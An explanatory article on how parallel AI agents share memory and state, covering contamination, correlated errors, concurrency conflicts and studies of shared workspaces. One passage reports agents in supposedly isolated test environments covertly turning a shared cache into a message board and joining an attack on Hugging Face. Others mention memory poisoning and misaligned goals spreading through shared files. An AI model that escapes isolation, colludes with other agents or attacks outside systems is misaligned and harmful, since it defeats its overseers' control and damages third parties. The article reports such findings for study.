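# How parallel AI agents share memory, and whether agents given the same prompt work independently

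## What do parallel agents share, and what can go wrong?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together, usually at the same time. Companies use these systems to write software, search the web and operate servers. Their size varies widely. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that starts three to five agents in parallel. Kimi Agent Swarm, a Chinese product, coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job, according to *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that change the same systems at once. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with general tools and a shared database.

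The agents in a group influence one another through what they can all read or change. They may also be so alike that they make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Either can spoil the group's result, and it is often hard to tell from the outside which one did.

### The agent and its context

An agent is a language model run in a loop, or in Anthropic's phrase, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a text and generates a continuation, which may include a request to use a tool: run this command, open that file, search for these words. An ordinary program around the model carries out the request and attaches the result to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text, and so on until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one turn of the loop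 as a formula, here without its indices for agent and time:

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

*Q* is the task, *o* is what the agent observes at this step, *m* is whatever it has retrieved from a memory, π is its policy (in practice, the model and its standing instructions), and *a* is the resulting next action. The action also depends on chance, because a model normally picks each next word partly at random.

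An agent's context is text that grows with every turn. It holds the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and everything the model has written so far. Lyu and colleagues describe it as append-only, meaning that new text is added to the end and earlier text stays the same, so the computer can reuse its work on the earlier text. A context also has a maximum length. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system cuts off a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

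In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define what is private to an agent by who can change it. Only the agent itself can directly change its context and its reasoning, so both are private. Anything that another agent's action can alter belongs to the environment, including the agent's own mailbox, because others can put messages there.

Tool calls are an agent's only access to that environment. When an agent reads a file, the content enters its context and does not update if the file changes. Suppose an agent reads a setting as 30, and another agent then changes it to 60. The first agent keeps using 30 until it reads the setting again or receives a message about the change. Yang and colleagues point out that a model reasons for seconds or minutes while a tool call finishes in milliseconds, so an agent spends most of its working time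 relying on information that is getting older.

### Shared state, scratchpads and long-term stores

Shared state is anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as a software project's files, database rows, a running server's configuration, a forum, or a store of notes. Some of it is what the agents are working on, like code they are repairing. The part that exists only so that agents can remember things and tell them to one another is usually called memory.

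A scratchpad holds notes for the task in progress, such as the plan, intermediate results and failed approaches. It may belong to one agent or to several. A long-term memory store keeps entries after the task has ended, for agents that start later. The two differ more in how they are used than in how they are built. Hu and colleagues treat both as one container that agents write to and read from at different times, which may be a text buffer, a database or a graph. A note written for one task can therefore be retrieved during another a month later, when it may no longer be correct.

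Zhongming Yu and Jishen Zhao, computer architects at the University of California, San Diego, compare the basic memory designs with those of computer hardware in an essay for the blog Computer Architecture Today. Agents that share one memory can quickly reuse each other's knowledge, but they can also overwrite each other's entries and read outdated ones. Agents with separate memories rarely interfere with each other, but their copies become inconsistent unless someone synchronizes them. Most real systems, they write, combine a private working memory with selected shared items. The comparison with hardware is limited because engineers worry about whether every processor sees the latest number, while an agent's stored plan or summary may be up to date and still be a guess, or wrong.

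Shared workspaces are much older than language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a speech-recognition system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. The system's specialist programs communicated through a global database called the blackboard, where any of them could record a hypothesis or modify an existing one. Every hypothesis had a credibility rating, which a plain notes file lacks.

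### Who hands out the work

In many systems, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task among agents called workers or subagents. In Anthropic's 2025 research tool, each worker searches in its own context and returns condensed findings to the lead agent, which waits for the whole batch before continuing. The workers cannot coordinate with each other. Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. It attributed the advantage mainly to the larger number of tokens a team can use, so the figure is weak evidence that shared memory helps.

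When agents report upwards, some information is lost at each handoff, which Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares to the game of telephone. A shared workspace avoids part of this loss because workers can read each other's findings directly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists shared state as a separate pattern, for work in which agents build on what others have found. A group can also work without an orchestrator. In a prototype by an engineer at Anthropic, Claude agents worked in parallel on one code repository, and each claimed its own tasks. If two tried to claim the same task, the version-control software git forced the later agent to pick another.

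Identical-prompt dispatch means starting several agents on the same model with the same instructions. People do this to cover more ground, or in the hope that agreement among the agents will serve as a check on the answer. It can also happen almost by accident, as when early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

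That episode is typical. Anthropic also observes that agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, but this variation doesn't show that their results are independent. In the formula, agents given identical prompts have the same π and the same *Q*. They also share much of *o* if they open the same files, and they can end up with the same *m* if they use one memory. The remaining differences come from chance, including its effect on what each agent reads.

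### Five agents and a failing test

Suppose a company's nightly test of its invoice export has failed four nights in a row. An engineer starts five agents, A to E, on the same model and with the same prompt, which asks them to find out why. All five can read the code and the logs, and they can read and change one notes file, their shared scratchpad. The test fails because somebody moved the nightly backup, which now locks the invoice table when the test runs. But the test's log ends with a database timeout, so the obvious explanation seems to be that the time limit is too short.

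**Conflict.** Agent B discovers the new backup schedule, and Agent D discovers from the database's records that something had locked the table. Both read the notes file a minute ago, and each now adds a line to its own copy and saves the whole file. D saves last, which erases B's line. Both findings were true, and each agent's actions would have been right if it had been working alone. This is called a lost update. A related problem is the stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed. Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict of this kind on a live cluster of servers, where two agents finished their tasks and reported success but left the cluster in a state that could not have resulted from running them one after the other, in either order.

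**Contamination.** This time the writes do not collide. Agent A looks no further than the last line of the log and writes in the notes, "Cause: time limit too short." This is a guess, but A records it as fact. Agent C reads the notes, skips the diagnosis and spends its run working out a better limit, which it also records. Agent E then finds two entries that agree, because C relied on A's. The group has now adopted A's mistake, even though the file kept every entry intact and in order.

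There is some evidence that agents are prone to this. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation, planted risky content in agents' memory and gave them harmless tasks. Most of the models appeared to trust what they retrieved and rarely examined it as cautiously as fresh input from outside. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better, so the weakness is not inherent to language models. The planted entries were also deliberately hostile, and agents may respond differently to an honest wrong guess like A's. The problem grows when several agents share a store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, warns that a corrupt entry can spread through the store faster than individual agents' safety checks can contain it, because every agent trusts the store.

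**Correlation.** Suppose the five agents have no shared notes file and each runs on a separate machine. Without communicating, all five open the same log, find the timeout, look no further and report that the time limit is too short. The engineer receives five matching reports and may feel rather sure of the answer, although the five reports together carry little more information than one. This tendency to fail on the same tasks more often than chance would produce is called error correlation.

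Agents also show a milder form of this similarity when they choose what to work on. In the repository prototype, each Claude agent usually picked up what its developer calls the "next most obvious" problem. This does little harm when there are many problems to work on. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a worse case, in which one failure blocks everything else, so every worker sees the same bug, edits the same place and invalidates the others' work. However, agents choosing the same task does not prove that they would give the same wrong answer to it.

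### Why one cure does not serve for all three

The obvious way to prevent contamination is to isolate the agents, so that each has its own workspace and none can read another's notes. In the example, this stops A's guess from reaching C and E, and stops D from erasing B's line. It doesn't help if all five agents misread the same log for the same reason. It also keeps B's true finding about the backup from reaching anyone until the end. And isolation has to cover more than the official memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Das and colleagues, who used system prompts to induce misaligned goals in agents. With the dedicated memory interface switched off, some of the agents passed those goals on through shared files.

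Measures that prevent conflict don't reduce contamination. If the agents have to take turns using the notes file, no line gets lost, but A's guess is preserved as reliably as B's finding. Lyu and colleagues consider a concurrent run correct if it is serializable, meaning that its outcome matches that of the same agents running one after another in some order. A contaminated run can meet this standard, because A's note would have misled C even if C had started after A finished.

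Sharing also reduces the agents' independence. Once C has read A's entry, C's report no longer counts as a second opinion, even if C would have reached the same view alone. If the engineer makes the agents less alike by telling each of the five to pursue a different theory, they are less likely to all wrongly blame the timeout, but they may well try five incompatible repairs on the same code.

Contamination and correlation look the same in the final reports, because either way five agents name the same wrong cause. To tell them apart, the engineer needs either a record of which agent read which note and when, or several repeat runs without the notes file to see whether the agreement persists. Published failure counts seldom let readers separate the two. Lyu and colleagues cite an audit of over 200 recorded multi-agent runs that attributed more than a third of all failures to "inter-agent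 misalignment". Yang and colleagues give 36.9% for this category and trace it to stale reads and inconsistent state, which are kinds of conflict. This is their interpretation, in a paper that argues for treating such failures as conflicts, and the category seems broad enough to include contamination, where an agent acts on another agent's wrong note. Five agents that made the same mistake separately would hardly appear in it, because nothing passed between them.

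## How is shared memory built, and does sharing improve the work?

Findings and mistakes spread more or less easily between agents depending on who may write to the shared memory, who reads it, and how soon. Agents that share a folder decide all this themselves as they work. At the other extreme, several copies of a model read each other's sentences while they are still being written.

### Shared files and message boards

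*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes the shared file tree that OpenAI's coding product Codex uses. The main agent, or orchestrator, and its subagents run in the same container (an isolated computing environment) and work in one folder. Any agent can change any file at any time unless locks or ownership rules prevent it. A change takes effect immediately, but the other agents see it only when they next open the file.

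On a message board, agents add posts instead of editing each other's text. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum but each had its own virtual machine. Their working files stayed separate, and they shared only what they chose to post. Agents see a new post only when they next check the forum, which may be much later or never.

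Agents can also create a board that nobody planned. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another noticed traces of other agents in a shared software package cache and turned part of it into a message board. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

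Many blackboard systems, such as Hearsay-II, have a control program that decides which agent acts next. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) replaces this program with a queue. Agents claim tasks from the queue, see what the others are working on, and append findings or corrections to a common record.

### An archive that agents search by meaning

A long-running store soon holds more than an agent can read, so agents have to search it. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, describes one such design in its guide *Parallel execution with shared memory*. A developer creates an archive and attaches it to several agents, giving each a tool to insert entries and another to search them. In Letta's example, a security analyst, a performance analyst and an accessibility analyst receive the same code at the same time. Each inserts its findings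 as separate entries, tagged by agent, topic and phase of work. Afterwards, a fourth agent, which can search but not insert, collects the findings and writes the report.

This kind of search usually matches texts by meaning. The software converts every entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the query and returns the entries with the nearest lists. An agent can therefore find a note about a timeout by asking about slow responses, even if the two texts have no words in common. However, a similar meaning doesn't show that an entry is correct or up to date.

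Agents using Letta's insert-and-search design cannot overwrite each other's entries. Letta says this prevents conflicts, but the archive can still hold two findings that contradict each other. Letta also says that search prevents duplicate work, which depends on agents searching before they start. Letta recommends doing so, but in its sample code the three analysts have instructions only to insert entries. They also start simultaneously, when the archive is empty.

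### A bank that admits selected steps

Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, take the decision to write away from the agents. Three teams work on the same question in parallel. Each has an orchestrator and workers that browse the web, open files, write code and run it. Without a common memory the teams often repeat each other's searches and calculations. The shared bank works as follows:

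1. A worker finishes a step, and the system writes a one-line summary of the result.
2. A small language model, the controller, considers the question, the summaries already in the bank and the new step. It answers yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the summary and the worker's full output enter the bank.
4. The orchestrators of all three teams see the summaries. An orchestrator that wants the details selects a summary, and the full output enters its context.

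The bank lasts only for the one question. Nobody can say in advance which steps deserve a place in it, because a step's usefulness depends on what other teams do later. Fioresi and colleagues therefore trained the controller by trial and error, with five complete runs of each training question. Every run received a reward:

*R* = *R*<sub>agg</sub> + λ*R*<sub>first</sub>

*R*<sub>agg</sub> is the score of the answer combined from all teams, *R*<sub>first</sub> is the score of the team that finished first, and λ sets how much the fast answer counts. The training program then compares each run with the others on the same question:

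*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

This credit applies to every yes-or-no decision in the run. A step earns a bonus if it entered the bank, an orchestrator later opened it, and the run scored above zero. Training makes decisions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. It also penalizes a high probability of "yes" to keep the controller from learning to admit everything. Without this penalty, the controller admitted 98.9% of steps.

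They trained the controller on only 33 questions from AssistantBench, a collection of web research tasks, and tested it on 181 others. They also tested it on GAIA, 165 questions that require several tools. With GPT-5.1 as the agents' model, the results were:

| What enters the bank | AssistantBench score | Time per task | GAIA score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bank | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
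| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps that a prompted model approves | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
| Steps that the trained controller approves | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

This is a fairly direct test of sharing, because the same three teams work with and without the bank. Sharing saved time under every rule. Its effect on accuracy is much less certain, because the gain of 1.2 percentage points on GAIA amounts to two questions out of 165. With a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, the gain was 5.6 points on both benchmarks. Admitting every step to the bank lowered accuracy below that of teams without one, which is consistent with the concern that irrelevant or misleading entries do harm.

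However, the trained controller admitted 84.9% of steps, so its advantage over the unfiltered bank must come from rejecting the other 15%, or partly from luck. The time savings also look smaller when compared with a single team, which scored 21.7% on AssistantBench in 724 seconds, less time than three teams with a bank took. Fioresi and colleagues measured elapsed time, which is a poor guide to how many tokens the teams used.

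*Ask on Demand* (2026) argues against choosing entries for shared memory when they are produced, because a detail that looks irrelevant then may become critical to another agent many steps later. In its design, agents keep their histories private until one of them asks a question. The asking agent must state what it lacks, what it already knows and which decision the answer will affect. A small trained gate approves or rejects the request. If the request is approved, the system searches the other agents' completed steps by keyword, picks the best-matching agent, and has that agent's model answer from its own records, with exact excerpts.

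The researchers trained the gate on paired runs. They restored a team to the moment before a request, let it continue once with the request approved and once with it denied, and compared the final scores. They repeated this at least five times per request. On two benchmarks, AppWorld and WebShop, they report better results than independent agents and a lower cost than earlier sharing methods. The drawback of asking late is that an agent must first notice that it lacks something, so one that wrongly believes it has found the cause of a failed test has no reason to ask.

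### Models that read each other's unfinished text

All these designs pass finished text from one agent to another. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) instead has agents share part of the model's working memory, called the attention cache. When a language model processes a token, it computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value, and stores them in this cache. To produce the next token, it compares a new list, the query, with all the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Normally each run of a model has its own cache.

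In Hogwild!, several copies of the same model work on one problem. Each copy writes to its own block of the cache and can read every block. As soon as one copy produces a token, the others can take it into account, without a tool call or message. The copies decide how to divide the problem and are prompted to check from time to time whether they are duplicating work.

The difficulty is that the workers see the blocks in different orders, so the same token stands at a different position for each of them. Many models encode position by rotating keys and queries, by an angle that depends on where the token stands. Rotating the whole cache afresh for each worker would be slow. Fortunately, the match between a query *q* at position *i* and a key *k* at position *j* depends only on the distance between them:

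⟨ρ(*q*, *i*), ρ(*k*, *j*)⟩ = ⟨ρ(*q*, *i* − *j*), *k*⟩

Here ρ is the rotation and the angle brackets stand for the comparison. The software can rotate only the new query and leave the stored keys unchanged.

Rodionov and colleagues tested this mainly on 817 difficult maths problems with the model QwQ-32B. Workers with a shared cache reached higher accuracy than a single worker in the same number of consecutive steps. Part of that gain could come from having more workers. In a control that helps check this, workers solved each problem separately, and the model then read all their solutions and gave an answer. This group also beat the single worker, but it did not outperform the workers with a shared cache.

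The method saves time more than computation. One worker took about 417 seconds to generate 8,192 tokens, while two together took 228 seconds and four took 121. The method worked poorly with very small models, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 failed to stay on task. Performance also became less reliable as the text grew longer, which matters for agents that run for hours.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents a system that lets a developer decide which processes can read which blocks. For example, one process might reason about a problem while another summarizes that reasoning for the user. The summarizer reads the reasoner's block as it grows, but the reasoner never sees the summary. The new system also handles recent models that mix ordinary attention with other mechanisms. Yakushev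 and colleagues acknowledge that when processes write while reading each other's blocks, the resulting cache matches no sequential run, so the design deliberately gives up serializability at the level of the cache. They found that the models could still work with the result.

### The search by 45 agents

The most striking figures in favour of sharing come from the forum experiment. Anthropic gave all 45 agents the same prompt, which was to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, in 15 open-source software projects. The agents also reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Separate agents without a forum found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

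But the two groups did not search the same code. The separate agents were told to focus on particular sections within each project's core directories, while the forum group could search anywhere, and about half of its findings lay outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding if only vulnerabilities in the core directories are counted. On that count, the forum group would have roughly five findings per million tokens and the separate agents three, even though the forum group spent some of its tokens outside the core. Sharing may therefore still have a real advantage, but a single comparison like this is weak evidence for it.

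Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the forum group missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Much of the difference between the totals seems to reflect where the agents looked and for how long. Anthropic observed that agents in the forum group built tools for themselves and specialized in particular types of flaw, which sharing may well have encouraged. Measuring the effect of sharing would require 45 agents with the same prompt and the same freedom to choose where to look, but no forum. The model also mattered a great deal, since a forum group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

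Looking for vulnerabilities is easy for a group because an agent that misses one does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic also asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. The games were bad under every form of organization it tried, and most groups either used the shared workspace poorly or hardly used it. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often proposed conflicting changes, most of which never entered the main version. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem largely by each keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

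### When agents need each other's results

Abrahamsson and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing much more cleanly. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a key-value store, in which an agent saves a value under a name. Two agents each had half of the same problem. For example, one had to add the digits of 861298 and the other had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither knew the other's number. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

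With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. With private stores and the same tools, they never both did. This shows that the store carried the information, but the agents had no other way to succeed at these tasks, so the result does not show how much a shared store would help with work that one agent could do alone.

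The agents usually looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty, so to benefit from it they had to save their own result and then look again. The prompt contained the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. Some other models never saved an intermediate result. The five agents with the failing invoice test also have to look again, because B's note about the backup helps only those that reopen the notes file after B has written it.

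Even in this tiny store, two entries collided in one run. The two agents with unrelated tasks both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer replaced the first. The agent that had written 52 looked again, found 77, recognized it as wrong and submitted 52.

The form of the store seems to matter too. *PatchBoard* (2026) compared several shared boards on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It reports that agents solved fewer tasks with either a plain board or one with structured fields than with a board whose software also validated every write.

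### One coding agent or several in the same folder

Lyu, Yin and Zhang ran the most thorough test on ordinary software work. They drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks in which an agent builds a whole program or library and hidden tests score the result. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written specification, while ProgramBench adds a working copy of the original program, which the agent can run to compare outputs. A Codex agent did each task alone and also with an extra sentence in its prompt allowing it to delegate to subagents in the same folder. When allowed to delegate, it did so in every run, typically starting seven to ten subagents. Each run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours.

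| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, alone | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, alone | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added between 1.2 and 4.7 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When the researchers compared the two conditions at equal spending, the lone agent did as well or better. The gain was always positive but small compared with the noise. Two GPT-5.6 Sol runs of the same kind on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of the 4.7 points came from a single task. A smaller replication with Claude Opus 5.5 found a similar gain on ProgramBench, at about three times the cost,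 and no gain on NL2Repo.

On ProgramBench the gain was larger for hard tasks, and the researchers looked there for explanations. They found evidence for three.

**Self-checking.** Lone agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even when many hidden tests still failed. On one task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the tests passing, and with subagents it reached 77%. A one-sentence instruction to start by exploring the original program brought the lone agent to 75%. Across 16 hard tasks, this instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The median gains were smaller, at 1.3 points for the instruction and 4.9 for subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, the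 average gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points.

Every subagent starts with an empty conversation, while a lone agent can get stuck making small edits to the same code. So the researchers cleared a lone agent's context every three hours and let it continue from the code it had left. In all six comparisons, it progressed faster during the first hour than an agent that kept its conversation, but it finished clearly ahead in only one. Starting subagents on the same code raised the score sooner, but didn't raise it further for the same money.

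**Modularity.** Groups divided their code into more files and shorter functions than lone agents did. In runs of many hours on delta, a tool for displaying differences between files, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines into one file. The group spread its code over 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. The researchers did not vary code structure on its own, so the link between modularity and score is only a correlation. As a partial check, they gave a lone agent the group's instruction to divide the work into modules. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the group's lead after four hours.

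None of these explanations requires the subagents to learn from each other's files, since a lone agent can also check more, start afresh or write smaller modules. The study also didn't test subagents in separate folders, so it can't show whether the shared folder helped or hurt.

It does show how dependent pieces of code can fail together. On a task called solar, the main agent of a group added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, but all of them used one-line programs, so it missed the bug. On another task, which was to build an interpreter for the language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and nine subagents each wrote a standard library. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of running function calls, but no agent was assigned to provide it. This omission accounted for 69 of the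 76 tests that only the lone agent passed.

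## How do simultaneous writes go wrong when no agent makes a mistake?

Agents that share a folder or a server can spoil each other's work even if each would have done its own task correctly alone. Database engineers have studied this problem since at least the 1970s and call the methods for preventing it concurrency control. Agents are more prone to the problem than ordinary programs, mainly because they are slow.

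### Minutes between reading and writing

A database transaction, such as a bank transfer, usually reads some values, calculates a result and writes it within milliseconds. An agent may reason for minutes between reading a file and writing to it, so other agents can change the file several times in between.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, λ times a minute on average, and an agent takes *T* minutes between reading the file and acting on it. The probability that the file changes in between is:

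*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

If four other agents each change the file once every ten minutes, λ is 0.4 per minute. An agent that reasons for two minutes will then act on outdated content about 55% of the time. A program that takes five milliseconds will do so about once in 30,000 attempts. Real agents don't write at random moments, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Agents also read very broadly. CoAgent (Lyu et al.) observes that they search entire code repositories and list everything on a cluster of servers before they start. Any of this may change while they work. Most changes are harmless, such as a new line in a log file, but an agent can't tell which ones matter unless it looks again.

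### Four hazards

In their ICML position paper, Yang and colleagues name four ways in which agents that each act sensibly can produce a bad result together.

A **stale read** can break a program that two agents are writing. Agent A reads a file of helper functions and writes code that calls one of them, `f_A`. Meanwhile, Agent B renames that function `func_A`. Both agents complete their tasks, but the program now calls a function that doesn't exist. This failure is at least easy to notice, because the program stops with an error as soon as somebody runs it.

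A **lost update** can go unnoticed for much longer. If one agent speeds up a function while another fixes a bug elsewhere in the same file, whichever agent saves second restores the old version of the code the other changed, and neither gets an error.

A **stale correction** can occur when agents coordinate through messages. Agent A sends everyone a plan, and Agent B finds a flaw and sends a correction, but Agent C begins to carry out the original plan before the correction reaches it.

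The fourth hazard is a **mismatch between message and action**. It arises in simulated worlds such as Minecraft, where agents send messages and also change their surroundings. Suppose an agent truthfully announces that it has left planks in a chest for a bridge. A second agent then takes the planks to make a door. A third agent reads the announcement and walks to the chest, which is now empty.

Stale corrections and mismatched messages are closely related to the stale read, because Yang and colleagues count an agent's mailbox as part of the shared environment. This makes their category very broad, since many misunderstandings between agents involve a message that is out of date by the time an agent acts on it.

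### The faulty image on a Kubernetes cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict on a live cluster that involved two stale reads at once. The cluster ran Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. For each program, Kubernetes keeps a deployment, which specifies how many copies to run and from which image (a packaged version of the program).

Agent A's task came from AIOpsLab, a set of server incidents from Microsoft Research. A faulty update had put three deployments, called geo, profile and reservation, on a wrong image, and A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo. A canary is a separate deployment that later receives a small share of the users' traffic, so that any fault affects few people. B was told to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image, but with no running copies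 yet.

| Time | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | geo, profile and reservation have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists all deployments | A has three repairs to make; geo-canary does not exist yet |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B's context contains the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary | geo-canary has the bad image; A's list is out of date |
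| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments | geo has the right image; B's reading is out of date |

Elsewhere in the paper, Lyu and colleagues put the repair of geo at 15.7 seconds, in a run they describe as identical up to about that point. The events occur in the same order in both accounts, and the anomaly depends only on that order.

Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary that used an image A had been repairing everywhere else. No alarm went off because the canary had no running copies. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent users to the canary.

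If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found geo-canary in its list and repaired it as a fourth faulty deployment. Either order would have left the canary healthy, so the result of the concurrent run matches neither. Running the agents together took about 32 seconds instead of 50.

A common precaution is to give each agent its own area to write in. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams are told to work on separate sets of files. But A and B already had separate write areas, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The problem arose because each read something the other was about to change. B read geo's image before A replaced it, and A read the list of deployments before B added an entry.

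Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. This is a little too generous to A. A's final check listed geo-canary, and A dismissed it as unrelated to the incident. An agent told to find every affected deployment might well have looked at the new deployment's image. But catching the problem this way would still have depended on timing, since B could have created the canary just after A's final check.

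### Serializability and the precedence graph

The canary run is not serializable. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to agents with separate tasks, rather than to subagents working for one parent. There must be at least one order of the agents for which two things hold:

1. Every agent's reads return what they would have returned if the agents had run in that order.
2. Every file, deployment or other object ends in the state that this order would have produced.

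If A and B had run one after the other, B could have read the bad image only by going first, and A's first list could have lacked the canary only if A went first. No order fits both observations, and neither order would have left the canary on the bad image.

With two agents there are only two orders to check, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million. Database theory therefore uses a shortcut, the precedence graph. It has one node for each agent and an arrow from agent X to agent Y whenever X has to come before Y. There are three reasons to draw such an arrow:

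- Y read something that X had written.
- Y overwrote something that X had written.
- Y changed something that X had already read.

If the arrows never form a cycle, you can order the agents so that every arrow points forward. Running them one at a time in that order would give the same result as the concurrent run, so the run is serializable.

In the canary case, A changed geo's image after B had read it, so there is an arrow from B to A. B added to the list of deployments after A had read it, so there is also an arrow from A to B:

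A → B → A

The lost line in the invoice example produces the same kind of cycle. Agents B and D both read the notes file before either saved it, so each saved a new version after the other had read the old one.

The graph test is stricter than serializability. Suppose geo had already been on the right image and A had written the same value again. The arrows would still form a cycle, but B would have copied the right image and the result would be fine. A system that forbids every cycle therefore also prevents some harmless runs. This matters more for agents than for databases, because stopping or repeating an agent can waste minutes of reasoning.

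### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues believe that many failures that look like poor communication or coordination are really conflicts of this kind. They limit the claim to systems in which agents read or change shared state while others are still reasoning. They expect weak reasoning, planning or communication to be the main problem when agents work from separate inputs.

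Their best evidence is that protecting agents from one another can change the results. They cite CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% when its agents had isolated workspaces and 55.5% when they didn't. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than the team without isolated workspaces. They also cite CodeR, which resolved 22% of its software issues when a task graph determined the order of dependent work and 10% without the graph. The CodeR comparison is harder to interpret, because removing the task graph may also remove a useful plan.

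Yang and colleagues defend concurrency control against four other views, including the view that sufficiently capable models will resolve conflicts themselves. They reply that conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. They also argue that negotiating in ordinary language uses tokens, and that developers cannot inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights.

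The formula above supports the first part of this reply if all the agents keep changing the same things. Better models can avoid this. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents on newer models largely avoided conflicting changes by keeping to their own files. But as the canary case shows, keeping to separate objects does not always help, and an agent can hardly allow for a change it doesn't know about. Yang and colleagues also object that the necessary training data doesn't exist. This seems a temporary obstacle at most, since they propose to create it by training models on conflict scenarios.

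There are good reasons to adapt existing database methods for agents, although some people think they are enough as they are. A database can lock a value so that nobody else changes it, or let all transactions proceed and restart one if they conflict. Yang and colleagues object that an agent may hold a lock for minutes while it reasons, and that a restart throws away a lot of work. Lyu and colleagues add that an agent's changes to a live cluster cannot be kept in a private draft until they pass a check. These objections don't count against the diagnosis that the problem is concurrency, which anyone who recommends database methods already accepts.

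The third view is that all copies of the shared state only need to match eventually. CRDTs (conflict-free replicated data types) guarantee this by merging changes automatically. They would prevent the lost line in the invoice notes, because the merge would keep both agents' lines. But Yang and colleagues point out that copies can match and still be wrong. The canary case is an extreme example, because there was only one cluster and so no differing copies. The state was wrong because it broke a rule about two objects, that geo-canary should have the same image as geo.

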